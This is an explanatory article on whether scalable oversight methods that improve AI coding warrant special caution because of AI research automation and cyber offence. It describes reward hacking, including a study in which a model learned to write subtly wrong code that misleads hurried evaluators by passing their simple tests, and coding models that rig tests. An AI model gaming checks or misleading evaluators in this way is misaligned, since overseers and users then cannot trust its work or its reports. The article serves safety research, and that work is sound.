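# Oversight methods that make AI models better at coding: are AI research automation and cyber offence reasons for special caution?

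## What oversight research is and why so much of it uses code

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research about supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot easily check. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the systems to be supervised as ones that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Scalable oversight methods let a weaker supervisor, human or model, reliably judge or train a more capable system. Researchers develop many of these methods on code, and supervising a model's coding better can also make the model better at coding. Such a gain is called a capability side effect, meaning an increase in what a model can do that comes from work meant to make it safer or easier to supervise.

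### The supervision problem

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of it. Developers then adjust its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human judgments. People grade a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their grades, and developers use its predictions as the reward signal for training the first model.

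RLHF works because judging an answer usually takes less time and skill than writing one. That advantage shrinks as outputs grow longer and their errors subtler. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

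Raters can miss bugs even in code far shorter than a million lines. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a short Python function that opens only files inside one permitted folder. The model's function checks whether the file's path begins with the folder's name. A rater who tries one file inside the folder and one somewhere else sees the function work correctly both times and approves it. But a different folder whose name starts with the same characters would also pass the check, so the function opens files that the user wanted closed off.

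*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a model on such approvals. It distinguishes the true correctness of an output, the approval of a person working under time pressure, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. Each step introduces errors, because hurried people miss flaws and the automatic score reproduces their mistakes. In a pilot study, evaluators checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched one another. After training, evaluators with ten minutes per program approved more of the model's work although its correctness barely improved, and their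 error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model now wrote programs that were partly wrong and harder to read but still passed whatever tests the evaluators thought of.

Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The study used one small model and ten student evaluators, so it cannot show how large the effect is in current systems. Still, Wen and colleagues did nothing to provoke the effect beyond rewarding the model for what human raters actually check.

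### Critics, debate and weak-to-strong supervision

A critic is a model that points out errors in another model's output. OpenAI's CriticGPT, built by McAleese and colleagues, takes in a request and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. On the file-opening function, it identified the path check as insecure and recommended a more robust one. The judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether the output is correct, can then check a specific claim about a specific line, which is much easier than searching the whole program for errors. To train the critic, contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written code, recorded what they had done, and ranked competing critiques of the altered code. Without a known bug to look for, a contractor might not notice what a critique had missed. The trained critic caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but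 it also reported more bugs that did not exist.

Debate adds an opponent that argues against the first model. In the game described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements as they compete to persuade a weaker judge. Suppose the question is whether the file-opening function is safe. One model says it is, and the other names a folder that the check fails to block. The first model must then address that folder or lose. The judge only has to read the line of argument that the two models picked out as decisive, not every possible argument about the function. Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

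They also offer a mathematical analogy for why a weak judge might be enough. Let the judge be a fast algorithm *H* that returns true or false. Alone, *H* can settle only questions that it can compute directly. If one model supplies an answer *x*, *H* can settle any question of the form "there is an *x* such that *H* accepts *x*", which covers questions whose answers are easy to check once found. Adding an opponent extends this to questions of the form "there is an *x* such that, for every objection *y*, *H* accepts *x*", and each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets *H* settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. Real models do not play perfectly and real judges are not algorithms, so the result shows what debate could achieve in principle.

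Experiments often use a simpler arrangement. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model writes a solution, a second model (the critic) agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model then judges whether it is right. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. The kind of judge may also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges more accurate, but groups of AI judges showed no significant gain.

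Weak-to-strong supervision involves no argument at all. A weak model labels a set of examples, mistakes included, and a stronger model trains on those labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising more capable AI. A weak teacher might label the file-opening function "correct". The student could copy that mistake. But it has already absorbed a great deal of secure and insecure code, and Burns and colleagues reason that the labels may only need to draw out what it knows, so that it ends up classifying the function as faulty in spite of its teacher. They measure success as the performance gap recovered:

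performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. In an invented example where the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half (0.5) of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues tried this on language tasks, chess puzzles and chat preferences, but not on programs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* later used a pair of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It reports that two human researchers reached a figure of 0.23 on a chat dataset, and that AI agents found methods that raised it to 0.97. The gain disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Researchers also combine the methods. In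 *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes critiques for the strong one to learn from. The idea is that a weak supervisor may be able to suggest a useful revision even when it cannot reliably label the whole answer.

### Why code is the usual test bed

An experiment on oversight needs a way to check whether the judge was right, and code can be checked with tests. A test runs a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers can hide the test results from the judge and later use them to score its verdicts. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic puzzles for this reason. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, notes that test results are also stable because they do not depend on any model's output, whereas a learned evaluator can drift as models change.

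*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) motivates its theory of debate with the example of a language model that drafts laws and contracts. No test exists for a contract, and experts would have to read the entire document to produce a single training label. Oversight methods would be most useful for tasks like this, so it is somewhat awkward to develop them on code, where a developer can often just run the tests.

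Only some code is this easy to check, however. Masud and colleagues find that tests take few resources and accurately measure correctness for short programs written from a description. Tests take more resources for repairs to a large codebase, and are often weak or unavailable for security vulnerabilities. The file-opening function is in the last group because it passes the ordinary tests that a rater would think to write. Code therefore includes easy cases, on which researchers can validate a method, and hard cases that resemble the eventual problem.

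Code also lets researchers test oversight on realistic tasks. McAleese and colleagues describe much of the earlier work on debate as a toy setting, in which judges answered multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories they had not read. They took their own examples from the data on which OpenAI was training ChatGPT, though these were short snippets with no surrounding codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic setup, with a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs, and that checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI.

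Customers also want automated code review. By October 2025 the same reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human reviewers become the bottleneck once software agents write most of the code, because the queue grows as agents get faster and each review becomes more hurried and superficial. The paper concludes that agents should take over inspection. Even if they shouldn't, the queue gives companies a commercial reason to build the tools that safety researchers want.

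### Two routes to a side effect

Oversight research can raise coding skill by two routes, which deserve separate names because they put the gain in different hands.

When oversight supplies the reward in training, a more accurate reward produces a better programmer. Suppose a model writes the file-opening function many times, sometimes with the flaw and sometimes without. A judge who overlooks the flaw rewards both versions, so training favours neither. If a critic helps the judge catch the flaw, only the sound version is rewarded, and the model learns to write it more often. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. In their experiments, debate mainly reduced wrongful approvals.

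Developers use the same techniques with no safety aim. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model, trained on preferences drawn from verified coding problems, that produced better coding models on one dataset than training on test results did. Researchers often assume, rather than test, that using oversight methods to provide rewards would improve a model. McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on critic-assisted ratings, because the experiment would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but conceded that a critic with consistent biases might have the opposite effect. Rewards from oversight methods would probably matter most where tests are missing or expensive, since elsewhere developers already have a fairly good training signal.

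The critic route doesn't require training another model, because the critic itself finds bugs. Anyone with access to it can use it on any code they can read. An attacker who read a comment meant to help a developer repair the file-opening function would also learn that the function is weak. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged this dual-use potential in 2024, but judged that CriticGPT was not good enough at finding bugs to change the balance in computer security.

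The routes call for different precautions. A company that restricts access to its critic limits the critic route but not the reward route, because it can still train on the critic's verdicts in private. Trębacz and colleagues treat the two uses as separate engineering problems. In their account, false alarms are tolerable in a check during training, which can also use extra information about the task, but developers will stop using a reviewer that annoys them with false alarms. Their code writer and code reviewer are still the same underlying model doing different tasks, so one system can end up with both gains.

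### What is at stake in a coding gain

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and science that improve AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation may cover a small part of this work or all of it. The paper counts software engineering as a key component, which is why coding skill is of interest.

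Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that AI has not reached that point. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the process as several feedback loops. They roughly estimate that these loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but are getting stronger.

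Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software or networks. Finding weaknesses also helps defenders, so Chan and colleagues ask whether defenders can use AI systems with this capability before harmful uses spread.

There are three main positions on whether a coding gain from oversight research calls for more caution than an equal gain in some other skill. The first is that it does, because coding skill feeds AI research automation, recursive self-improvement and offensive hacking in a way that few other skills do. The second is that it doesn't, largely because oversight research may add little to the coding gains that would have happened anyway, since companies already spend heavily on making models better at coding. The third is that the side effects are real but worth accepting for the sake of differential progress, which means speeding up protective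 work relative to dangerous capabilities, because people will soon depend on code that they cannot check unaided.

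## The case for treating coding gains as a special risk

In its strongest form, the argument for special caution has five steps:

1. Some oversight methods make AI models better at coding.
2. Better coding speeds up AI research, so the gain raises the rate of AI progress as well as its level.
3. The same skill helps people and AI systems to find and exploit flaws in software.
4. A comparable gain in a skill such as summarising does much less of either.
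5. Equal gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, can therefore carry unequal risk.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. People have argued for most of its parts in print, but usually when writing about something other than oversight research.

### Where the premises come from

People on both sides of the debate accept that oversight work can raise capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, pointed to early work that trained language models on user preferences across various tasks, including summarisation and code generation. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences tends to make a model more capable in general. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to topics that advance both fields, lists scalable oversight and gives RLHF as the best-known case of alignment work that improved capabilities.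 Neither work claims that coding improves more than other skills, and the argument does not depend on that claim.

The main evidence for the link to AI research comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic says that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how AI systems could drive recursive self-improvement by enlarging the effective research workforce. The authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their claim is about AI systems that can do research, and coding is only one part of research, so the inference that better coding leads to faster research needs its own evidence.

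Anthropic also states the premise about hacking in its announcement of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a lasting advantage. The company says the capabilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable for finding and fixing flaws. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that AI might advance faster in hacking than in other dangerous fields because entire hacking operations take place online and training favours skills that developers can easily check, such as coding.

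The comparison with summarising has no obvious source, and the claim that better summaries help neither AI research nor hacking is false if taken literally. A researcher with good summaries of new papers works a little faster, and so does an attacker with a good summary of a system's documentation. But the case for special caution requires only that better coding helps much more, and there is a fair reason to think it does. An AI agent can change a program, run it, see whether the result improved and try again, all without a person, whereas it has no quick test for whether a summary left out the point that mattered. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research earlier than most other work, partly because it is digital and has many clear measures of success. Easy automatic checking also attracts oversight researchers to code, which helps explain why they work in a domain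 where gains may be unusually risky.

William MacAskill's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to concluding that coding gains should be treated as a special risk. MacAskill calls the ability to do AI research and development "the most worrying capability". He considers AI for cancer screening generally beneficial, and thinks AI for forecasting can help against the risks that other capabilities create. He therefore proposes that an international project restrict the most dangerous capabilities and encourage the most helpful ones. The note does not discuss oversight research, and MacAskill describes it as closer to work in progress than a finished publication.

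Developers and scientists already treat some capabilities as more dangerous than others. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that the leading AI companies' safety plans all track the ability to accelerate AI research as a potentially dangerous capability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a red line that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024, which would bar AI systems from improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and participation.

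### A higher level or a faster rate

A benchmark score measures a model's skill at one moment. If better coding speeds up research, it also changes how quickly later models improve, which the score does not measure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progresses by 10 units a year. An improvement in summarising worth 1 unit puts AI 1 unit ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and that lead stays the same. A coding improvement that makes AI research 5% faster gives no immediate lead, but it raises progress to 10.5 units a year, so the lead grows to 1 unit after two years and 2.5 units after five.

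The lead could grow even faster if some of the extra progress goes into better coding, which would speed up research again. OpenAI warned of such a loop in 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing the risks of new models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the passage, which describes a burst of gains too fast for people to anticipate.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly further advances become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe this with a quantity called the returns to research effort, written *r*. In a simplified version of their reasoning, the efficiency of AI software, *S*, grows in proportion to *E*ʳ, where *E* is all the research effort so far. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort quadruples efficiency. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double efficiency.

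Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. More efficient software lets the same computer chips run more AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to *S*, and therefore to *E*ʳ. Dividing by *E* gives the rate at which total effort grows:

growth rate of research effort ∝ *E*ʳ⁻¹

When *r* is below 1, this rate falls as effort accumulates, and the acceleration fades. The rate is constant when *r* is exactly 1 and keeps rising for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, though with substantial uncertainty.

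The formula applies only once AI systems do all AI research. People still do a good deal of it, so a coding gain from an oversight method today would make research somewhat faster and bring full automation somewhat nearer. If *r* is above 1, the main harm from the gain may be that the acceleration starts earlier.

Faster AI progress would be less worrying if safety research sped up by the same amount, although other safety work would still have less time. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research gets clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. Its author spent about a week on the question and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that safety may also be harder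 to accelerate because it is harder to measure. It adds that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up when AI progress does. A coding gain could therefore widen the gap between capabilities and safeguards even if safety researchers use the same coding tools as everyone else.

### Weighing gains by domain

The argument can take the form of a weighted sum. For each domain, such as coding or summarising, take the gain that an oversight method produces and multiply it by a weight, meaning the added risk per point of gain:

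risk of a method = (coding gain × coding weight) + (summarising gain × summarising weight) + …

The case for special caution is that coding gains add much more risk than gains in most other domains, because they can speed up AI research and help with hacking. The risk from faster AI research depends on how far ahead one looks, since a faster rate of progress adds more over five years than over one. Gains in some skills may instead reduce risk, as MacAskill believes of forecasting.

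The table compares two imaginary methods under three views of how dangerous a one-point gain in coding is. One method raises a model's coding score by 2 points, and the other raises its summarising score by 10 points. Neither changes anything else. Each point of summarising has a weight of 0.5. Every number in the table is invented.

| View of coding | Part for AI research | Part for hacking | Coding weight | Risk of the coding method | Risk of the summarising method |
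|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It speeds up AI research and helps attackers | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| It speeds up AI research, but defenders gain as much as attackers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| It helps attackers but hardly speeds up AI research | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

On the first view, the coding method carries twice the risk of the summarising method even though its gain is only a fifth as large. It is still riskier if hacking is assumed to add no risk, but the summarising method becomes riskier if AI research is assumed to add none. Different invented numbers could have made hacking the deciding factor. With gains of these sizes, the coding method is riskier only if a point of coding is more than five times as dangerous as a point of summarising. No one appears to have measured that ratio.

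The sum adds points from different benchmarks as if they were equal, but a rise from 40 to 42 on one test may mean much more or much less than a rise from 90 to 92 on another. It also leaves out how gains interact. Better coding may add little risk in a model that loses track of a task after ten minutes, but a lot in one that can work alone for days.

Weights also depend on who can use the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the risk from a hazard as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. For hacking, the hazard is the model's skill at attacking software, exposure is how many systems attackers can reach with it, and vulnerability is how many flaws defenders have left open. If a company keeps a bug-finding critic to itself, exposure falls, and so does the part of the weight for hacking. The part for AI research may not fall,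 because the company's own researchers are the most likely to use the critic to speed up their work.

### The older worry about capability externalities

The general worry about side effects is older than the argument about coding. Hendrycks and Mazeika called these side effects "capabilities externalities". They imagine two models that improve equally on some measure of safety, but one also becomes more intelligent. Since intelligence can help or harm safety, only the other model is a clear improvement. They therefore ask safety researchers to measure effects on both safety and capabilities, and to improve the balance between them.

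Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs. Image classifiers tend to get better at it as they become more accurate, so a method has to improve detection at the same level of accuracy, rather than merely raise accuracy, to make them safer than they would have become by default.

Hendrycks and Mazeika treat general capabilities as roughly a single quantity. The measures they suggest for side effects include image recognition accuracy and scores in Atari video games. Their questionnaire for authors has one tick-box that covers recursive self-improvement together with helpfulness, data compression and a dozen or so other goals. They distinguish between defence and offence when they recommend research topics. In computer security, they favour tools that detect threats over automated penetration testers, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, because attackers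 could easily repurpose the testers. But their measures of side effects don't make this distinction.

The AI researcher David Krueger applied the worry directly to scalable oversight. People often motivate the field with the example of an AI system that runs a company. Krueger argued that developers should not be trying to build such systems, and should instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge. On that view, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research, because a method for supervising harder tasks mainly makes those tasks possible. He later said his main objection was that before an AI assistant can help show that a system is safe, someone must show that the assistant itself is safe, and he did not think anyone had. Krueger objected to ambitious tasks of every kind, so his argument gives no reason to worry more about code than about business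 strategy.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that companies already have strong incentives to advance capabilities, so anyone who wants to advance them for the sake of alignment should have to make a stronger case. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* instead presents the overlap between alignment and capabilities work as an attraction, telling capabilities researchers that alignment work can improve their models and help them launch products.

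More recent proposals go only part of the way towards a finer assessment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and asks that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether malicious or irresponsible people could exploit the technique. This assessment would cover the hacking risk but probably miss the AI research risk, which can arise without a malicious user.

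*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund for alignment work and summarises the work's side effects in one number, ρ. This is the correlation between the funded work and a general capabilities component, the main statistical pattern in how models score across many benchmarks. A ρ of 0 means the work is unrelated to general capabilities, and the fund would pay only for projects whose measured ρ is below a set threshold. But such a component weights benchmarks by how scores vary across models, not by how much harm a higher score could do, so a project that improves coding could have the same ρ as one that improves summarising.

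The coding argument replaces that single number with a weight for each domain, and uses two mechanisms to explain why coding's weight should be high. Compared with the older worry, it calls for more caution about code and less about many other domains. An oversight method whose only side effect is better summaries would need little extra care, even if the effect were large.

### What would have to be false

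The argument fails if the coding gain is negligible, because a gain near zero matters little however heavily it is weighted. Oversight methods can improve coding, but they may not improve it by much. Experiments can measure the gain by training or assisting a coding model with an oversight method and comparing it with one that had ordinary training or help.

The argument is also much weaker if coding is not what holds AI research back. Chan, Winter and colleagues list several obstacles that faster programmers would not remove. Discoveries become harder to make as researchers exhaust the easy ones, and additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however quickly someone writes the code for it. Newman, Khan and colleagues note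 in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If those observers are right, a coding gain is more like a one-time advance than a lasting increase in the speed of research.

The case for special caution about hacking depends mainly on whether attackers gain more than defenders. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI could speed up protective measures as much as attacks in largely digital fields such as cyber security. They contrast this with biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one at a time. If defenders keep pace, the hacking part of the coding weight could be close to zero, or even negative. The balance may also vary over time, since an attacker can use a newly found flaw before the affected system's owner has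 installed the fix.

The argument could also fail if most oversight methods improve all skills in similar proportions. A method that teaches a model to reason more carefully about code, for example, may teach it to reason more carefully about everything. Weighting each skill separately would then rank the methods in nearly the same order as a single overall capability score, so there would be little point in singling out coding. The argument is most useful if some methods improve coding much more than they improve other skills, which researchers can check only by testing several domains.

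Even if all five premises are true, extra caution achieves little when the same gain would have arrived anyway. The sum should count only the difference that the oversight research makes. If a company would have found the same 2-point coding improvement a month later, the research adds one month of risk, plus whatever follows from that month's head start. The sum also leaves out a method's benefits, so a method with a high total could still be worth using if better supervision of AI-written code prevents more harm than the coding gain adds.

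## The case against singling out coding

Even if oversight research makes models better at coding, it may not call for special caution. AI companies may have been about to make the same gains themselves. Coding may rarely improve without everything else improving too. Or AI research may be held back by a lack of some other skill, such as judgement on problems with no clear answer. Side effects on that skill would then matter more than side effects on coding.

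### Companies already pay for better coding

How much an oversight method adds to the coding gains that companies would have made anyway, which is its counterfactual effect, is largely a question of timing. Take again the invented case in which AI progresses by 10 units a year and a coding improvement makes AI research 5% faster. If a company would have found an equally good improvement three months later, the oversight method raises the rate of progress for those three months only. AI ends up 0.125 units ahead, which is four or five days of ordinary progress. Ignoring any compounding along the way,

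lasting lead ≈ speed-up × head start

so a head start of two years would produce a lead of about five weeks.

Head starts in coding are probably short. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes developers as investing heavily in specialised training data and Anthropic as having concentrated on coding agents. Few companies put comparable effort into better summaries, so the objection applies to coding in particular and not just to side effects in general. With the invented weights used earlier, a point of coding is ten times as dangerous as a point of summarising. If the coding gain is also brought forward by only a tenth as much time as the summarising gain, the two add the same risk.

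Reward hacking, in which a coding model rigs the tests instead of fixing the program, makes the model a worse product, so by 2026 developers had commercial as well as safety reasons to stop it. A safety researcher who keeps adjusting the training tasks until the visible cheating disappears is probably doing what a product team would have done anyway. But a team that only wanted fewer rigged tests would have had less reason to try inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed so that it does not learn to cheat without permission.

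Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, says that alignment work on products is often interchangeable with capabilities work, because a company can assign it to researchers with no particular interest in safety. He was replying to *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, about how much alignment researchers have advanced AI capabilities. Much of their disagreement concerns RLHF, the best-documented case of a safety method with a large commercial use.

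### The dispute over human feedback

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards methods such as debate. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that the capability gains from safety research are normally a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, they are not trying to speed up progress, and adding people to a field brings diminishing returns. He also thought that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway. In a later footnote, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

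Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano thought might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general-purpose AI. He also included the effect of a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that ChatGPT as a whole had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks.

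These estimates are guesses about different things. Christiano's figure of a few days is for his own contribution, whereas the longer estimates are for a product that many people built. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his estimate RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks.

They also disagreed about whether a simpler method would have worked as well. Christiano believed that training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, since people were impressed by a capable model that was free and easy to talk to. Ngo points to an OpenAI result from before ChatGPT, in which raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 with over a hundred times as many parameters, which Ngo says had learned by imitation. He passes on the caveat that the comparison probably favours the small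 model, because it had been trained to please raters of this kind.

Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, is a rougher comparison. Microsoft apparently released it without RLHF, and it became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka took this as a sign that imitation was not an adequate substitute for RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. It is unclear from this episode which explanation is right.

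Even if RLHF mattered a lot, someone else might have developed it soon afterwards. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done so or found something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman had safety motives too, and that no company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF process. Ngo makes the same criticism of the whole field, arguing that the people most likely to do the work instead were also alignment researchers who told themselves that someone else would do it. Each of them could have been right that their own effect was small, even if the group had a large one.

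This reply is good for RLHF in 2018 but weaker for coding in 2026, because plenty of people with no safety motive would still be trying to improve coding rewards if every safety researcher stopped working on code. It applies more strongly to a research community deciding whether to promote a new method that only its members are pursuing.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, meaning a stock of unused potential. People would underestimate AI for longer, then advance it more abruptly once they noticed. Ngo answers that almost anyone can defend speeding up almost any part of AI development by assuming that some other part will later slow things down. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's record, agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. They fit coding especially poorly, because if better software alone can keep accelerating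 AI research, using up its potential early starts the acceleration sooner.

A researcher who counts how much sooner a method brings better oversight must also count how much sooner it brings better coding. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done much for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That is a fair answer, but it applies to harms as well as benefits.

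### Why the effect is not zero

Some people who work on dual-use methods hold three inconsistent beliefs: that a small team can make their method work without enormous effort, that the method overlaps with what capabilities researchers want, and that companies have already found all the easy capability gains, so a small team could not speed them up. If the first two beliefs are true, the method is itself an easy capability gain, and if a small team has just found it, the companies had missed it.

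A researcher has to give up one of these beliefs. The overlap is hard to deny for many coding methods, because a critic that catches more bugs is useful to any software company. The researcher could concede that the method barely works, but then it would do little for oversight. The remaining option is to concede that companies had missed the method but argue that they would soon have found it. This position is consistent and is the version of the objection worth defending, but it requires an estimate of how much sooner the research gives companies the method. A large research budget does not by itself show that a company was about to try a particular idea. The head start may be longer for developers of open-weight models, who might not have found the method on their own.

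Bringing dangerous AI forward even slightly does some harm, because some protective work needs calendar time more than effort. Campaigners for a pause have to build support. Researchers with a promising new alignment technique have to raise money, and engineers have to develop ways of verifying how others use their computing power. Some theoretical work has to be done in sequence because each idea depends on the one before. Faster AI progress reduces the time available for all of these projects by the same amount. If 500 people work on them and dangerous AI arrives one week sooner, they lose 500 weeks of work, or roughly ten person-years.

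In 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk, Christiano considered losing a week a minor loss. The loss is greater when more people are doing that work. But he expects most of the useful safety work to happen once AI systems are close to being dangerous. If he is right, losing a week now matters less than losing one in that later period, and a gain that companies would soon have made themselves mainly shortens the time before it.

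A related argument is that commercially useful safety work also has small benefits. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, the commenter Raemon argued that companies eventually fix problems that are easy to see, so fixing them early gains little, while people lose years in which they could have studied harder problems. Another commenter replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix long before it is obvious enough for governments to halt development until someone fixes it. Early fixes could therefore still be useful.

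Heavy company spending therefore weakens the special-risk argument but doesn't refute it. An oversight method that slightly improves an ordinary coding reward may speed up a leading company by only days. The spending objection is much weaker for an unusual method that works well, since nobody can assume that a company was about to find it.

### Skills that rise together

Benchmark scores suggest that coding often improves together with other skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

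Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 62% within a category and 46% between categories. A model's rank on one test is therefore fairly informative about its rank on a test in another category, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. These figures cover all the categories together, so those for coding alone could be higher or lower.

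Epoch AI has also used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The first such sum captures about half of it. Every benchmark listed has a positive weight, and the coding tests count about as much as the others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
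| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 0.29 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Advanced mathematics | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 0.23 |
| GSO-Bench | Making software run faster | 0.22 |

Because scores are correlated in this way, Epoch AI can summarise a model's results on 39 benchmarks in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a shared scale. The index predicts most individual scores well.

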